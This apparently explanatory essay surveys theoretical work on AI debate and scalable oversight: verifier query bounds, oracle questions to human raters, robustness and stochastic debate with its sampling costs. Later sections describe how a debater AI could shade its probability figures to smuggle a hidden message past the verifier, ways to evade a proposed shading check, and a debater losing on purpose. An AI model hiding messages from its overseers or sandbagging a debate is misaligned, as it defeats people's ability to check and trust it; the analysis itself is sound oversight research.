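*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) defines a measure of how much the verifier has to read. For a function *f* that takes *n* bits and returns one, the debate query complexity DQC(*f*) is the fewest bits the verifier can read in a debate protocol that always gives the right answer. The verifier can read bits from the input or from the debaters' messages, which can be any length, and can choose each bit based on those it has already read.

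The main tool is the written transcript, applied to a circuit. A circuit is a network of gates that each take two bits and return one, such as AND, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its size is the number of gates. If a circuit computes *f*, then

DQC(*f*) ≤ log(size) + 3,

where the logarithm is to base 2. To prove this, suppose Alice claims that the output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. If she is wrong, either some gate's value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the output gate has the value 1. Bob sends the number of such a gate. The verifier reads this number, which takes log(size) bits, and then reads Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. Everyone knows the circuit, so the verifier knows what kind of gate it is and can check it.

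A circuit with a million gates needs 20 bits for the gate number, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The verifier therefore reads 23 bits, and only the last three concern the computation.

The paper also gives a protocol closer to halving, in which the debaters walk from the output gate back to the input. At an AND gate that Alice says is 0, she points to an input that is 0. At an OR gate that she says is 0, Bob points to an input that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of *x*, which the verifier looks up. The protocol uses at most one bit for each layer of gates, plus one for the input. It works well for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers the bound is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for pointing to a gate.

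No protocol can do much better than log *n* if *f* depends on all of its *n* input bits. A verifier that reads *k* bits, choosing each one according to what it has seen, can look at fewer than 2ᵏ different places over all possible debates. If that number is less than *n*, there is some input bit it never looks at. Changing this bit can change the right answer without changing which debater can force a win. For a million input bits, the verifier has to read at least 20. Choosing at random what to read hardly helps, since the verifier still needs at least log *n* − 3 bits if it may err up to a third of the time.

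The paper's main theorem is that the functions with query complexity O(log *n*) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length.

One direction of the proof starts from the 2018 result that debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time verifier can settle these problems. That verifier reads a polynomial number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a last stage in which Alice writes out the verifier's computation, gate by gate, and Bob points to an error. The new verifier checks only that gate, and it reads O(log *n*) bits because the logarithm of a polynomial in *n* is at most a constant times log *n*.

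The proof of the other direction uses the fact that a verifier that reads only O(log *n*) bits can look at only polynomially many places. The debaters can skip every round the verifier never looks at, leaving a debate of polynomial length. The hint is a table of polynomial size that lists what the verifier reads next after each possible series of bits and what it finally decides.

### Is it really about 20 bits?

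The theorem doesn't prove Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that verification needs "only around 20 queries" for inputs of a million bits, however complex the problem. Twenty is the lower bound for inputs of that size, while the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that Alice writes out. In the proof for PSPACE/poly, this is the verifier's circuit, which can be much larger than the input.

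| Size of the circuit, for *n* = 1,000,000 | Bits the verifier reads, at most |
|---|---|
| *n* gates | 23 |
| *n*² gates | 43 |
| *n*³ gates | 63 |

The notation O(log *n*) hides this because the exponent becomes a constant factor.

A better protocol might need fewer bits than the table gives, but a counting argument shows that 20 can't be enough for every function. A verifier that reads at most 40 bits is a decision tree with about 2⁴⁰ branching points, which can be described in fewer than 2⁴⁶ bits. An arbitrary function of 55 of the input bits takes 2⁵⁵ bits to describe, one for each possible setting, so most such functions need a verifier that reads more than 40 bits, even though they all have circuits of fewer than *n*³ gates.

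Proving this for a particular problem is much harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a problem in NP needs at least log *n* + 6 bits, which is about 26 for a million input bits, then it needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound they cite for such a problem is about 5*n* gates, so proving the log *n* + 6 bound would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

The difference between 20 bits and 63 hardly matters to the verifier, but Alice has to write down the value of every gate, which for *n*³ gates takes 10¹⁸ bits, or about 125 petabytes. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters. The paper leaves open whether the verifier could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power.

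Most of these bits tell the verifier where to look, and the rest are the inputs and output of a logic gate, which can be checked without a person, so they aren't human judgements either. A single question to a rater in the 2023 protocol could easily be 100 words long, or about 5,000 bits. The 2026 paper has no oracle, and it lists the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem. Its method of reducing the verifier's work has Alice write out the gates of the verifier's circuit, which everyone must know. She can't do this for a human rater's judgement.

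## Why a second debater is needed when the last step is a human judgement

For problems with an exact mathematical definition, the verifier doesn't need Bob. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, and that the verifier will almost certainly notice a lie. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. Debate with two provers reaches the same class. Bob becomes necessary when the computation includes questions to a rater.

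### How one prover can be enough

With a single prover, the verifier uses algebra and random numbers in place of Bob. If true is 1 and false is 0, "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. These expressions match the logic when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as *x* = 5.

Suppose Alice claims that all four settings of *x* and *y* make "*x* or *y*" true, when only three do. The verifier asks her to add up the expression over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and send the result as a formula in *x*. The true formula is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. Alice needs values that add up to 4, so she sends 2*x* + 1. The verifier picks a number at random, say 5. Alice's formula gives 11, but the verifier computes *x* + *y* − *xy* at *x* = 5 for both values of *y* and adds the results to get 5 + 1 = 6. Two different straight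 lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, the probability that it fails to catch Alice is at most one in a million.

With more variables, the verifier can't do the remaining addition itself, so it keeps asking Alice for a formula in the next variable and picking a random number for that variable. Once every variable has a number, it calculates the value of the whole expression once. If Alice lies, she almost always has to keep lying, and the verifier catches her in the last calculation. A random point is good enough here because a lie about the total makes Alice's formula wrong almost everywhere, whereas in halving Bob has to know where the lie is.

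The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem achieves something similar for written solutions to problems in NP. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe how a solution can be encoded so that a verifier learns something useful about its correctness from only three randomly chosen bits. The encoding spreads the effect of any error over much of the text, and repeating the test makes a wrong verdict unlikely.

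### Why the algebra fails with a rater

Suppose the expression contains a rater's answer, *O*(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are bits of the question. At the end, the verifier may need the value of *O*(5, 17). The rater can say whether clause 41 is ambiguous, but 5 and 17 are not bits, so they don't encode a question the rater could answer. If the verifier had code for *O*, it could rewrite that code as algebra, as it did with "or", but nobody has code for a human judgement.

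These theorems are false with a black box, so a cleverer proof would not help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two papers from 1994 for this. Chang and others proved that IP = PSPACE fails with probability 1 if the black box gives random answers, and Fortnow constructed a black box for which the PCP theorem fails.

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever the black box is. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

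The debate theorems of the previous two sections do relativize. Halving and the written transcript both end with the verifier checking a single step of the machine *M*. If *M* queries in that step whether clause 41 is ambiguous, the verifier puts the same question to the rater. The verifier only needs answers to queries that *M* could have made, so the proof works for any oracle.

Adding a second prover doesn't guarantee that a proof relativizes. In 1997 Feige and Kilian used two competing provers to decide PSPACE problems in fewer rounds, but their proof relies on algebra and doesn't relativize.

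### One lie among 10,000 answers

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove that no single-prover method can reduce the number of questions a verifier must ask an oracle for every computation that consults one. "ROM" stands for random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random, so some reveal nothing about the others. For every time limit *t*, they describe a problem that a machine can solve in *t* steps, but that a verifier with one prover can't check by asking only a vanishing fraction of *t* questions. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and even if the verifier only needs protection against lying provers with limited computing power.

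Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a rater would approve all 10,000 of its clauses, and the rater would reject clause 7,312. Alice imagines a rater who approves clause 7,312 and otherwise agrees with the real one. She then does exactly what an honest prover would do if this imaginary rater were the real one.

The verifier receives the same messages it would receive if the contract were fine, in which case it would have to accept. It can tell the two situations apart only by asking about clause 7,312. If it asks about 100 clauses at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding the bad one. To find it half the time, it has to ask about 5,000. Lying takes Alice hardly more work than giving an honest proof, so limiting her computing power doesn't help.

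Bob does the search for the verifier. He predicts the rater's answers to all 10,000 questions, compares them with Alice's, and sends the number of a clause where they differ, 7,312, which takes 14 bits. The verifier then asks the rater about that clause only. It doesn't have to trust Bob, because Alice wins if the rater approves the clause he names.

The second prover also has to be an opponent. Another classical theorem, MIP = NEXP, concerns two provers who can't communicate during questioning but may have agreed on a lie beforehand. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the results that don't relativize. Two allies could both insist that the rater approves clause 7,312, and questioning them separately would reveal no contradiction.

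### When a few wrong answers don't matter

The impossibility result depends on computations in which one wrong answer can change the outcome. Chen and colleagues look at computations where this can't happen. They call a computation with ℓ questions to the oracle ε-robust if its output stays the same when someone falsifies up to εℓ of the answers. A falsified answer may lead the computation to ask different questions later on. The later answers don't count as falsified as long as they are right for the new questions. (Robustness in this sense also puts an upper limit on fractional block sensitivity, a different measure of how easily errors can overturn a conclusion.)

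Their most efficient protocol for robust computations has three stages.

1. Alice runs the whole computation, lists every question with its answer, and commits herself to the list by sending the verifier its Merkle-tree hash.
2. Alice proves that she knows a list with this hash for which the computation outputs yes. The answers are now ordinary data, with no black box involved, so the classical single-prover methods work again.
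3. The verifier picks 2/ε places in the list at random. Alice reveals those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle. If any answer differs, it rejects.

If Alice's conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers in her list must be wrong. The probability that 2/ε random checks miss every wrong answer is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 1/e², or about 14 per cent.

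For 10,000 judgements and ε = 1%, the conclusion stays the same if any 100 answers are wrong, so a false conclusion needs at least 101 wrong answers. The verifier asks 200 questions, 2% of the total. If it asks 1,000, the probability of missing every wrong answer falls to about 1 in 23,000.

For ε = 1/10,000, the conclusion still holds if one answer is wrong, but perhaps not if two are. The formula gives 20,000 questions, twice the number of judgements, so the verifier might as well ask about every judgement. Without repeating questions, it still needs about 6,300 to find one of two wrong answers with the same reliability.

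| ε | Wrong answers the conclusion survives, out of 10,000 | Questions with one prover (2/ε) | Questions in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 20,000 | 1 |

As in the disputes between servers, the hashing protects the verifier only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are safe against provers with unlimited computing power. In those protocols, however, the verifier's work grows with εℓ times the depth of the computation, and the number of questions grows with the number of rounds in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

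Guan and colleagues avoid the hashing and most of this extra work by rewinding Alice. The verifier saves her state after she has worked out her list, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. Like the copies in cross-examination, she can't adapt an answer to questions she doesn't remember. The number of questions is still proportional to 1/ε, and the guarantee fails if Alice can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

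Guan and colleagues tested this protocol with a classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle, on computations with between 256 and about 67 million oracle questions. The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, with an error probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. For 76 random checks to be that reliable on a large computation, a false claim must require about 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong, so these computations must have been extremely robust. Even then, the verifier saved time compared with running the computation itself only when there were about seven million questions or more.

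### How many tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to turn this into a theorem and which realistic tasks would qualify.

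Majority voting doesn't solve the problem with the contract. It works well against honest mistakes scattered over many clauses, but Alice can put all her false answers on one clause. If five raters judge each of the 10,000 clauses, she only has to falsify three of the 50,000 answers, all about clause 7,312. The conclusion stays correct with any two false answers, so ε is 1 in 25,000. Adding more raters can never raise it to 1 in 20,000, because falsifying a bare majority of the answers about one clause is always enough to change the conclusion.

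A statistical review of published studies is a better candidate, since a few wrong decisions about which studies to include often wouldn't change its result. But if the review involves only 300 decisions and ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions and saves little.

The verifier could also reject an honest Alice. If she predicts the rater wrongly on 1 per cent of the questions, a robust conclusion is still right, but 200 random checks find at least one of her mistakes about 87 per cent of the time, and the verifier then rejects. The theorem rules this out by assuming she has exact access to the oracle. The debate theorems make the same assumption, and in a debate a single wrong prediction is enough for Bob to win.

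### When the oracle has a structure the verifier can use

Chen and colleagues' other protocol needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to a polynomial *G* that encodes all the questions and a polynomial *F* that encodes all the answers. She proves that the computation outputs yes with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point *u*, asks Alice for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and asks the oracle whether *O*(*G*(*u*)) = *F*(*u*).

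One wrong answer makes *F* a different polynomial from *O*(*G*), and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. With 10,000 questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the probability that the verifier misses a wrong answer is below 1 in 10³².

However, *G*(*u*) is usually a point like (5, 17) that doesn't correspond to a real question, and the oracle must still have an answer there. A polynomial can extend any database of yes-or-no entries to such points, so the protocol could work for a fixed copy of the web if the verifier has a trusted source for the extended values. A rater can't supply an answer at these points. One could replace the rater with a neural network trained to imitate them, whose code is available, but then the proof would be about the network's judgement and not the rater's.

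*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) uses digital signatures instead. If the oracle signs every answer, Alice can't falsify any of them, and she can prove that the computation used only signed answers. The verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything, even if a single answer decides the outcome. This suits a database that can sign millions of answers automatically. It saves no human time when the oracle is a human rater, because the rater has to answer and sign all 10,000 questions before Alice can give her proof, whereas in debate Alice and Bob only predict the answers.

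For robust computations without signatures, Goldwasser and Kalai give a proof system in which Alice sends her whole proof in one message. The verifier needs a secret key so that Alice can't tell which answers it will check. They prove that a public verifier that uses no randomness can't do the same with few questions and short public parameters. This holds even when the computation only takes the majority of the oracle's answers.

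### Does debate need an honest debater?

Chen and colleagues set out to do without Bob because they doubt the assumptions behind debate. They argue that debate requires both AI systems to have equal abilities and a proper incentive to debate, and one of them to be truthful. Guan and colleagues add that supervision matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI system, and that debate in effect gives the verifier a powerful ally.

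The objection about equal ability doesn't apply to the theorems so far, because their honest strategy wins against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. Bob has to be able to run *M* and predict the rater's answers. If he can, Alice's greater ability doesn't matter, because she can't make the rater approve clause 7,312. Her ability becomes dangerous when she can write an argument that Bob can't check in full.

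The objection about truthfulness is stronger. The theorems don't assume that either system is honest. When Alice lies, Bob can win by exposing her, whatever his motives. But if training hasn't taught him to find the false step, or if he loses on purpose, the verifier accepts the lie. In a single-prover protocol, the verifier would probably reject it without help.

For a robust task, a verifier could add 200 random checks to the debate in case Bob fails. If only one of 10,000 clauses were bad, those checks would find it just 2 per cent of the time, so the verifier would depend almost entirely on Bob.

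## Checking a step whose answer is a probability

In the protocols so far, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't. If ten raters read clause 41, seven may call it ambiguous and three may call it clear. When Bob disputes what Alice wrote about the clause, the winner depends on which rater the verifier asks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this in Theorem 6.2 of their 2023 paper by making the oracle random. Each time the oracle receives a query *z*, it independently picks a rater at random and returns that person's answer, so P[*O*(*z*) = 1] is the share of raters who would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers who train language models on human feedback already model ratings this way.

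The output of the machine *M* is now random too. *M* decides a problem if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 whenever the right answer is yes, and with probability below 1/3 whenever the right answer is no. The theorem doesn't cover questions where this probability falls between 1/3 and 2/3. How often raters give each answer defines the right answer, so a mistake that most raters share counts as correct.

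### Debating a rate instead of an answer

In the review of studies on caffeine and learning, *M* asks a rater whether each study has a clear methodological flaw and discards the study if the rater says yes. Suppose Alice writes out the whole transcript as before. If three quarters of raters would see a flaw in a study, *M* could have received either answer. A dishonest Alice could therefore write down whichever answer suits her for each of 300 studies. The transcript as a whole might be extremely improbable, but Bob couldn't point to any single step that is false.

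In the stochastic protocol, Alice therefore commits to a probability at each step, and the answer is then sampled randomly. Round *t* goes as follows.

1. Alice states a figure *p̂*ₜ, the probability that the next bit of the transcript is 1, given the earlier bits that the step reads.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
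3. If the result is at most *p̂*ₜ, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.

If Bob stops the debate, the verifier asks many raters the question and compares the share who answer yes with the probability Alice gave. Bob wins if the gap reaches a fixed tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier asks no raters and outputs the last bit of the transcript.

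Suppose Alice says that 3/4 of raters would see a flaw in one of the studies. For the draw, she supplies 0.62 and Bob supplies 0.81. These add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the answer is "flawed" and the review leaves the study out. Bob can dispute Alice's figure of 3/4 but not the draw. If he stops the debate here, the question goes to raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

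Both debaters supply a number so that neither can control the draw. If Alice made the draw alone, she could truthfully state a probability of 3/4 and then announce whichever answer she wanted. If Bob picks his number uniformly at random, the result is also uniform, whatever number Alice picks. This fails if she can see Bob's number before choosing hers, so the protocol gets the numbers by cross-examining separate copies of the debaters.

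The debate takes *T* rounds instead of the one needed for the written transcript, because Alice can't state the next probability until she knows the result of the last draw.

### How far off Alice's figure may be

Nobody knows the raters' exact rates. Alice, Bob and the verifier each estimate them from samples, so the protocol has to forgive small differences. How small depends on a number *d*, and the proof arranges for each party's estimate to be within 1/(8*d*) of the true rate, except with a small probability. If we call this distance one unit, the rules work like this:

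- An honest Alice's figure is less than one unit off, and so is the verifier's estimate. The two differ by less than two units, which is the verifier's tolerance, 1/(4*d*). Alice therefore survives the check.
- An honest Bob stops the debate only if Alice's figure is at least four units from his own estimate. His estimate is less than one unit off, so hers must be more than three units off. The verifier then finds a gap of more than two units and rules for Bob.

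An honest Bob almost never stops a debate that he goes on to lose, but he may let through figures that are nearly five units wrong. A dishonest Alice can make an error that large at every step, always in her favor.

### The Lipschitz constant *K*

Whether these small errors matter depends on the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a constant *K*. A machine *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at the oracle *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′,

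sup_*x* |P[*M*ᴼ(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*ᴼ′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup_*z* |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|,

where "sup" stands for the largest value over all inputs *x* or all questions *z*. In other words, if no question's yes-rate changes by more than some amount, the chance that *M* outputs yes changes by less than *K* times that amount.

If Alice misstates every probability slightly, the debate is equivalent to a run of *M* with a slightly different population of raters. If all her probabilities are within 1/*d* of the true values, *M*'s chance of outputting yes changes by less than *K*/*d*. The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, so the change is less than 1/150. Bob is responsible for catching any error larger than 1/*d*.

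*K* is never more than about *T*, since each of *T* steps can contribute one error, and some computations reach this limit. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and passes only if one rater for each clause says yes. If all raters would approve every clause, the contract is certain to pass. If one rater in 10,000 would reject each clause, it passes with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Lowering each clause's approval rate by 0.0001 therefore lowers the chance of passing by 0.63, so *K* is at least 6,300. Smaller changes in the rates bring the ratio between the two changes close to 10,000, which is *T* here.

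A majority vote is much less sensitive. Suppose *M* asks *T* raters the same question, two thirds of the population would say yes, and *T* is very large. The majority is almost certain to say yes until the yes-rate falls to 1/2, where the result switches to an almost certain no. The most damaging change therefore moves the rate just past 1/2. It changes the rate by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 and the result by 1, so *K* is near 6. *K* is lower for smaller votes, about 3.9 with 101 raters and 5.6 with 10,001.

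This depends on the raters clearly favouring one answer. If 50.2 per cent of them would say yes, a vote of 10,001 raters comes out yes about two thirds of the time, which is just enough for *M* to count as deciding the question. A tiny shift in opinion then changes the probability of a yes a lot, and *K* is about 78. For a vote this close, *K* grows like √*T*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example that is as bad as the unanimous contract, a machine that outputs the XOR of *n* answers, which is 1 if the number of yeses is odd. If each of 1,000 otherwise certain answers has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the result is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. They argue that there is hardly any point in trying to do a computation accurately if such small errors can ruin it, because any estimate of what people think contains errors of this size.

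That is convincing for XOR, since nobody needs to know whether an odd number of raters said yes. But requiring every clause to be acceptable is sensible, and it was the paper's motivating example. The theorem gives no saving for that requirement if one randomly chosen rater decides each clause.

Voting can fix this. Suppose 301 raters judge each of the 10,000 clauses, the majority decides, and at least two thirds of the population approve every clause. Lowering all the approval rates by three percentage points then changes the contract's chance of passing by less than 1 per cent. If the number of raters per clause grows in proportion to log *T*, *K* stays bounded however long the contract is. Voting didn't help in the single-prover protocols, because Alice could put all her false answers on one clause. In a debate, Bob catches a large lie about one clause. He misses only small errors spread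 over many clauses, and voting removes those. Voting doesn't help when raters are almost evenly split on a clause.

### What Theorem 6.2 promises

Suppose a *K*-Lipschitz machine *M* decides a problem in *T* steps, asking the oracle questions of length *l*. Then there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which

- the honest debaters do O(*K*²*T* log *T*) work,
- the verifier does O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) work, and
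- the verifier puts O(*K*²) questions to the oracle.

Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Theorem 7.2 gives the same bounds when Alice has to propose the plan herself.

The honest side can lose through bad luck because *M* is guaranteed to be right only two thirds of the time. The proof starts from 2/3, subtracts 1/150 for the small errors in Alice's figures, and multiplies by 49/50 twice, once for the risk that one of her estimates is badly off and once for the risk that the verifier's is. The result is about 0.634, which is more than 3/5. On Bob's side, the proof adds similar allowances to 1/3 and gets exactly 2/5.

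Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The majority result of about 130 debates is right about 99 per cent of the time.

The *K*² appears because halving the tolerance requires sampling four times as many raters, and the tolerance has to shrink as 1/*K*. The theorem therefore saves the verifier work only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are most interested in the case where *K* doesn't grow.

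### Twenty million judgements

When Bob stops a debate, the verifier draws *r* = 192*d*² log 100 samples. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance 1/(4*d*) is 1/600. The logarithm is the natural one, because it comes from a bound on sampling error that is a power of e. So

*r* = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The verifier would have to collect about 20 million opinions to settle whether one study has a methodological flaw. Alice would win with an answer of 3/4 if between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent of the raters saw the flaw. If the debate were repeated 130 times and Bob stopped it every time, the verifier would need about 2.6 billion opinions in total.

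The table applies the same formula to four ways of reaching a verdict from 10,001 judgements.

| How *M* reaches its verdict | *K*, about | Judgements the verifier collects if Bob stops the debate |
|---|---|---|
| It says yes with probability equal to the share of yeses | 1 | 20 million |
| It takes a majority vote, and 2/3 of raters would say yes | 5.6 | 600 million |
| It takes a majority vote, and 50.2% of raters would say yes | 78 | 120 billion |
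| It requires a yes from everyone | 10,000 | 2,000 trillion |

Simply running *M* would take 10,001 judgements in each case.

These constants were chosen to keep the proof simple, and the number of samples is easy to reduce. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on sampling error, shows that 32*d*² log 100 samples give the same reliability, which is 3.3 million for *K* = 1. The proof allows Alice's small errors to change the result by only 1/150, but the honest side would still win more than half the time if the change were much larger. With *d* = 15*K*, the same argument gives completeness 0.576 and soundness 0.46, and the verifier needs about 33,000 samples for *K* = 1.

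For the clear majority vote, *d* can be small, because the proof uses the Lipschitz condition only for oracles within 1/*d* of the real one. If two thirds of raters would say yes, a shift of 1/7 still leaves a comfortable majority, so *d* = 7 is enough. The verifier then needs about 7,200 judgements, whether the vote has 10,001 raters or a billion.

The verifier might also be able to avoid sampling. If only 500 people are qualified to judge the study and each has a settled opinion, asking all of them once gives the exact rate.

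Even with these improvements, the proof requires more ratings than a developer would normally collect for one label. With 100 raters and a true rate of 3/4, the observed share can easily be eight percentage points off. For errors that large, the proof guarantees nothing when *K* is 1 or more.

The number is still constant in the sense given in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about the 2023 paper: "independent of the original computational cost". The verifier needs the same 20 million judgements for a computation of a thousand steps as for one of a trillion. With the published figures and *K* = 1, the debate saves human work only if *M* would ask raters more than 20 million questions, and a review of 300 studies would require far fewer. The deterministic protocol needs only one question, so it saves work even when *M* would ask only a few.

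The debaters need similar precision. An honest Alice estimates each rate from 192*d*² log(100*T*) samples, about 80 million per step when *K* = 1 and *T* is a million. The samples are predicted answers rather than real ones, and a language model might state a rate directly without simulating raters one by one. But its figure must still be within 1/1200 of the true rate, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If Alice honestly predicts 75 per cent and the true figure is 76, Bob can stop the debate and win.

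### The computer-checked proof

Google DeepMind published a version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the post announcing it, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The paper says the main purpose of the exercise was to learn Lean.

In the formal version, unlike the published one, the random draw is a fixed part of the protocol, so the debaters don't supply numbers and no copies are needed for the draw. According to the entry *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the proof covers correctness and counts the oracle queries, but doesn't yet cover memory or other computing time. The proof also uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition from the published version, which makes the theorem a little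 stronger.

The numerical constants differ too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. The figure of 20 million therefore belongs to the protocol as published. When a mathematician asked whether completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5 were marks out of five, Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and that it only mattered that they were above 1/2. (The formal version gives soundness as Bob's chance of winning, so 3/5 there corresponds to 2/5 in the paper.)

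A computer-checked proof is useful here because the published proof tracks many small errors over *T* rounds, and a mistake would be easy to miss. Such a proof can't establish whether real raters' answers behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### What a winning debater can convey

The tolerance creates another problem, separate from wrong verdicts. Alice can make her figure slightly too high or too low without affecting who wins, so she can use the difference to send a message. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this for the stochastic protocol.

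One example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice argues correctly that it is, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. She can win with arguments that also suggest this.

In the mathematical version, the message is a single hidden bit *Q*, either +1 or −1. At each step, Alice estimates the rate honestly and then adds Δ to it if *Q* is +1, or subtracts Δ if *Q* is −1. Holland and colleagues measure how much this gives away by the mutual information

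*I*(*Q*; what the verifier sees | *x*),

which is the number of bits by which the debate reduces uncertainty about *Q* for someone who already knows the question *x*. It is zero if the debate reveals nothing about *Q*. If *Q* was equally likely to be either value, it can be at most one bit.

The paper proves two things about this strategy. First, if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), half a unit in the terms used above, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that *M* outputs yes. Second, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until *Q* is essentially known. (The paper's discussion section has Δ*T*, but the theorem and its proof have Δ².) The second result assumes that the true rates lie between 1 and 99 per cent, since a step whose answer is certain leaves no room for shading.

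For *K* = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. A shift this small cannot be detected in a single draw, but it accumulates over many steps. If raters are evenly split at each step, then after 2400² (about 5.8 million) steps, someone can guess *Q* correctly about 98 per cent of the time by comparing the number of yeses with the number expected from honest figures.

That observer has to know the honest figures very precisely, and a person reading the debate wouldn't. Holland and colleagues say their measure concerns the information available to the verifier, whether or not the verifier notices it. The danger is more plausible if another AI system that can estimate the same rates reads the transcript. Holland and colleagues mention transcripts that developers keep for audits or reuse for other purposes.

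Alice's stated figures can reveal much more than the draws. Holland and colleagues assume that the verifier sees a figure only when Bob stops the debate at that step. An honest estimate from *R* samples is a multiple of 1/*R*. Adding or subtracting Δ generally produces a number that isn't, and the remainder shows which was done, so a single exact figure can reveal *Q*. Anyone who stored all of Alice's figures wouldn't need millions of steps to learn *Q*, and Alice could put a longer message in the later decimal places. Rounding the figures would remove much of this information, and Holland and colleagues list their precision among the things a designer could change.

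The bridge example is broader than the theorem. Alice can choose among true arguments without a tolerance, and in the deterministic protocols she can already choose among plans that all work. An appendix to the paper illustrates this with a search for any marked entry in a long list. Suppose three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and the hidden question is which half that is. A program that returns a marked entry at random is always correct, so no correctness check could prevent its answer from revealing about 0.19 bits about the hidden question.

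### A check for persistent shading

To partly address this problem, Holland and colleagues also let Bob stop the debate on the grounds that Alice's figures have leaned the same way over the last *W* rounds. The verifier then samples raters for each of those rounds and adds up the differences between their answers and Alice's figures. Honest errors tend to cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √*W*, whereas if Alice shades every figure by Δ in the same direction, the shading adds up to *W*Δ.

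If Alice shades every figure by at least 1/(*d*√*W*), where *W* is the length of the window in rounds, her chance of winning is provably at most 1/150. An honest Alice with the right answer wins at least 3/5 of the time. Catching shading of 1/(16*d*) requires a window of 256 rounds, since √256 = 16.

This requires far more sampling. The verifier takes 192*d*² log(100*W*) samples for each round in the window, or about 11 billion judgements for *K* = 1 and *W* = 256. Even then, Alice can shade just below the detectable level and rely on a longer debate. Δ²*T* is then about *T*/(*d*²*W*), which for a billion steps is more than 170, easily enough to reveal the hidden bit. Keeping Δ²*T* small requires a window that grows in proportion to the computation, so the number of judgements is no longer constant.

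Alice could also avoid the check altogether by alternating the direction of her shading each round, starting with up when *Q* is +1 and down when it is −1. The differences then cancel within any window, but a reader who knows the pattern learns as much from each round as before. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, in which Alice shades in the same direction every round, not to make the transcript confidential.

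## When the honest debater cannot find the false step

In every protocol so far, an honest Bob finds Alice's false step by carrying out the computation himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported debates between people in which the honest debater knew the opponent's argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments in the physics debates

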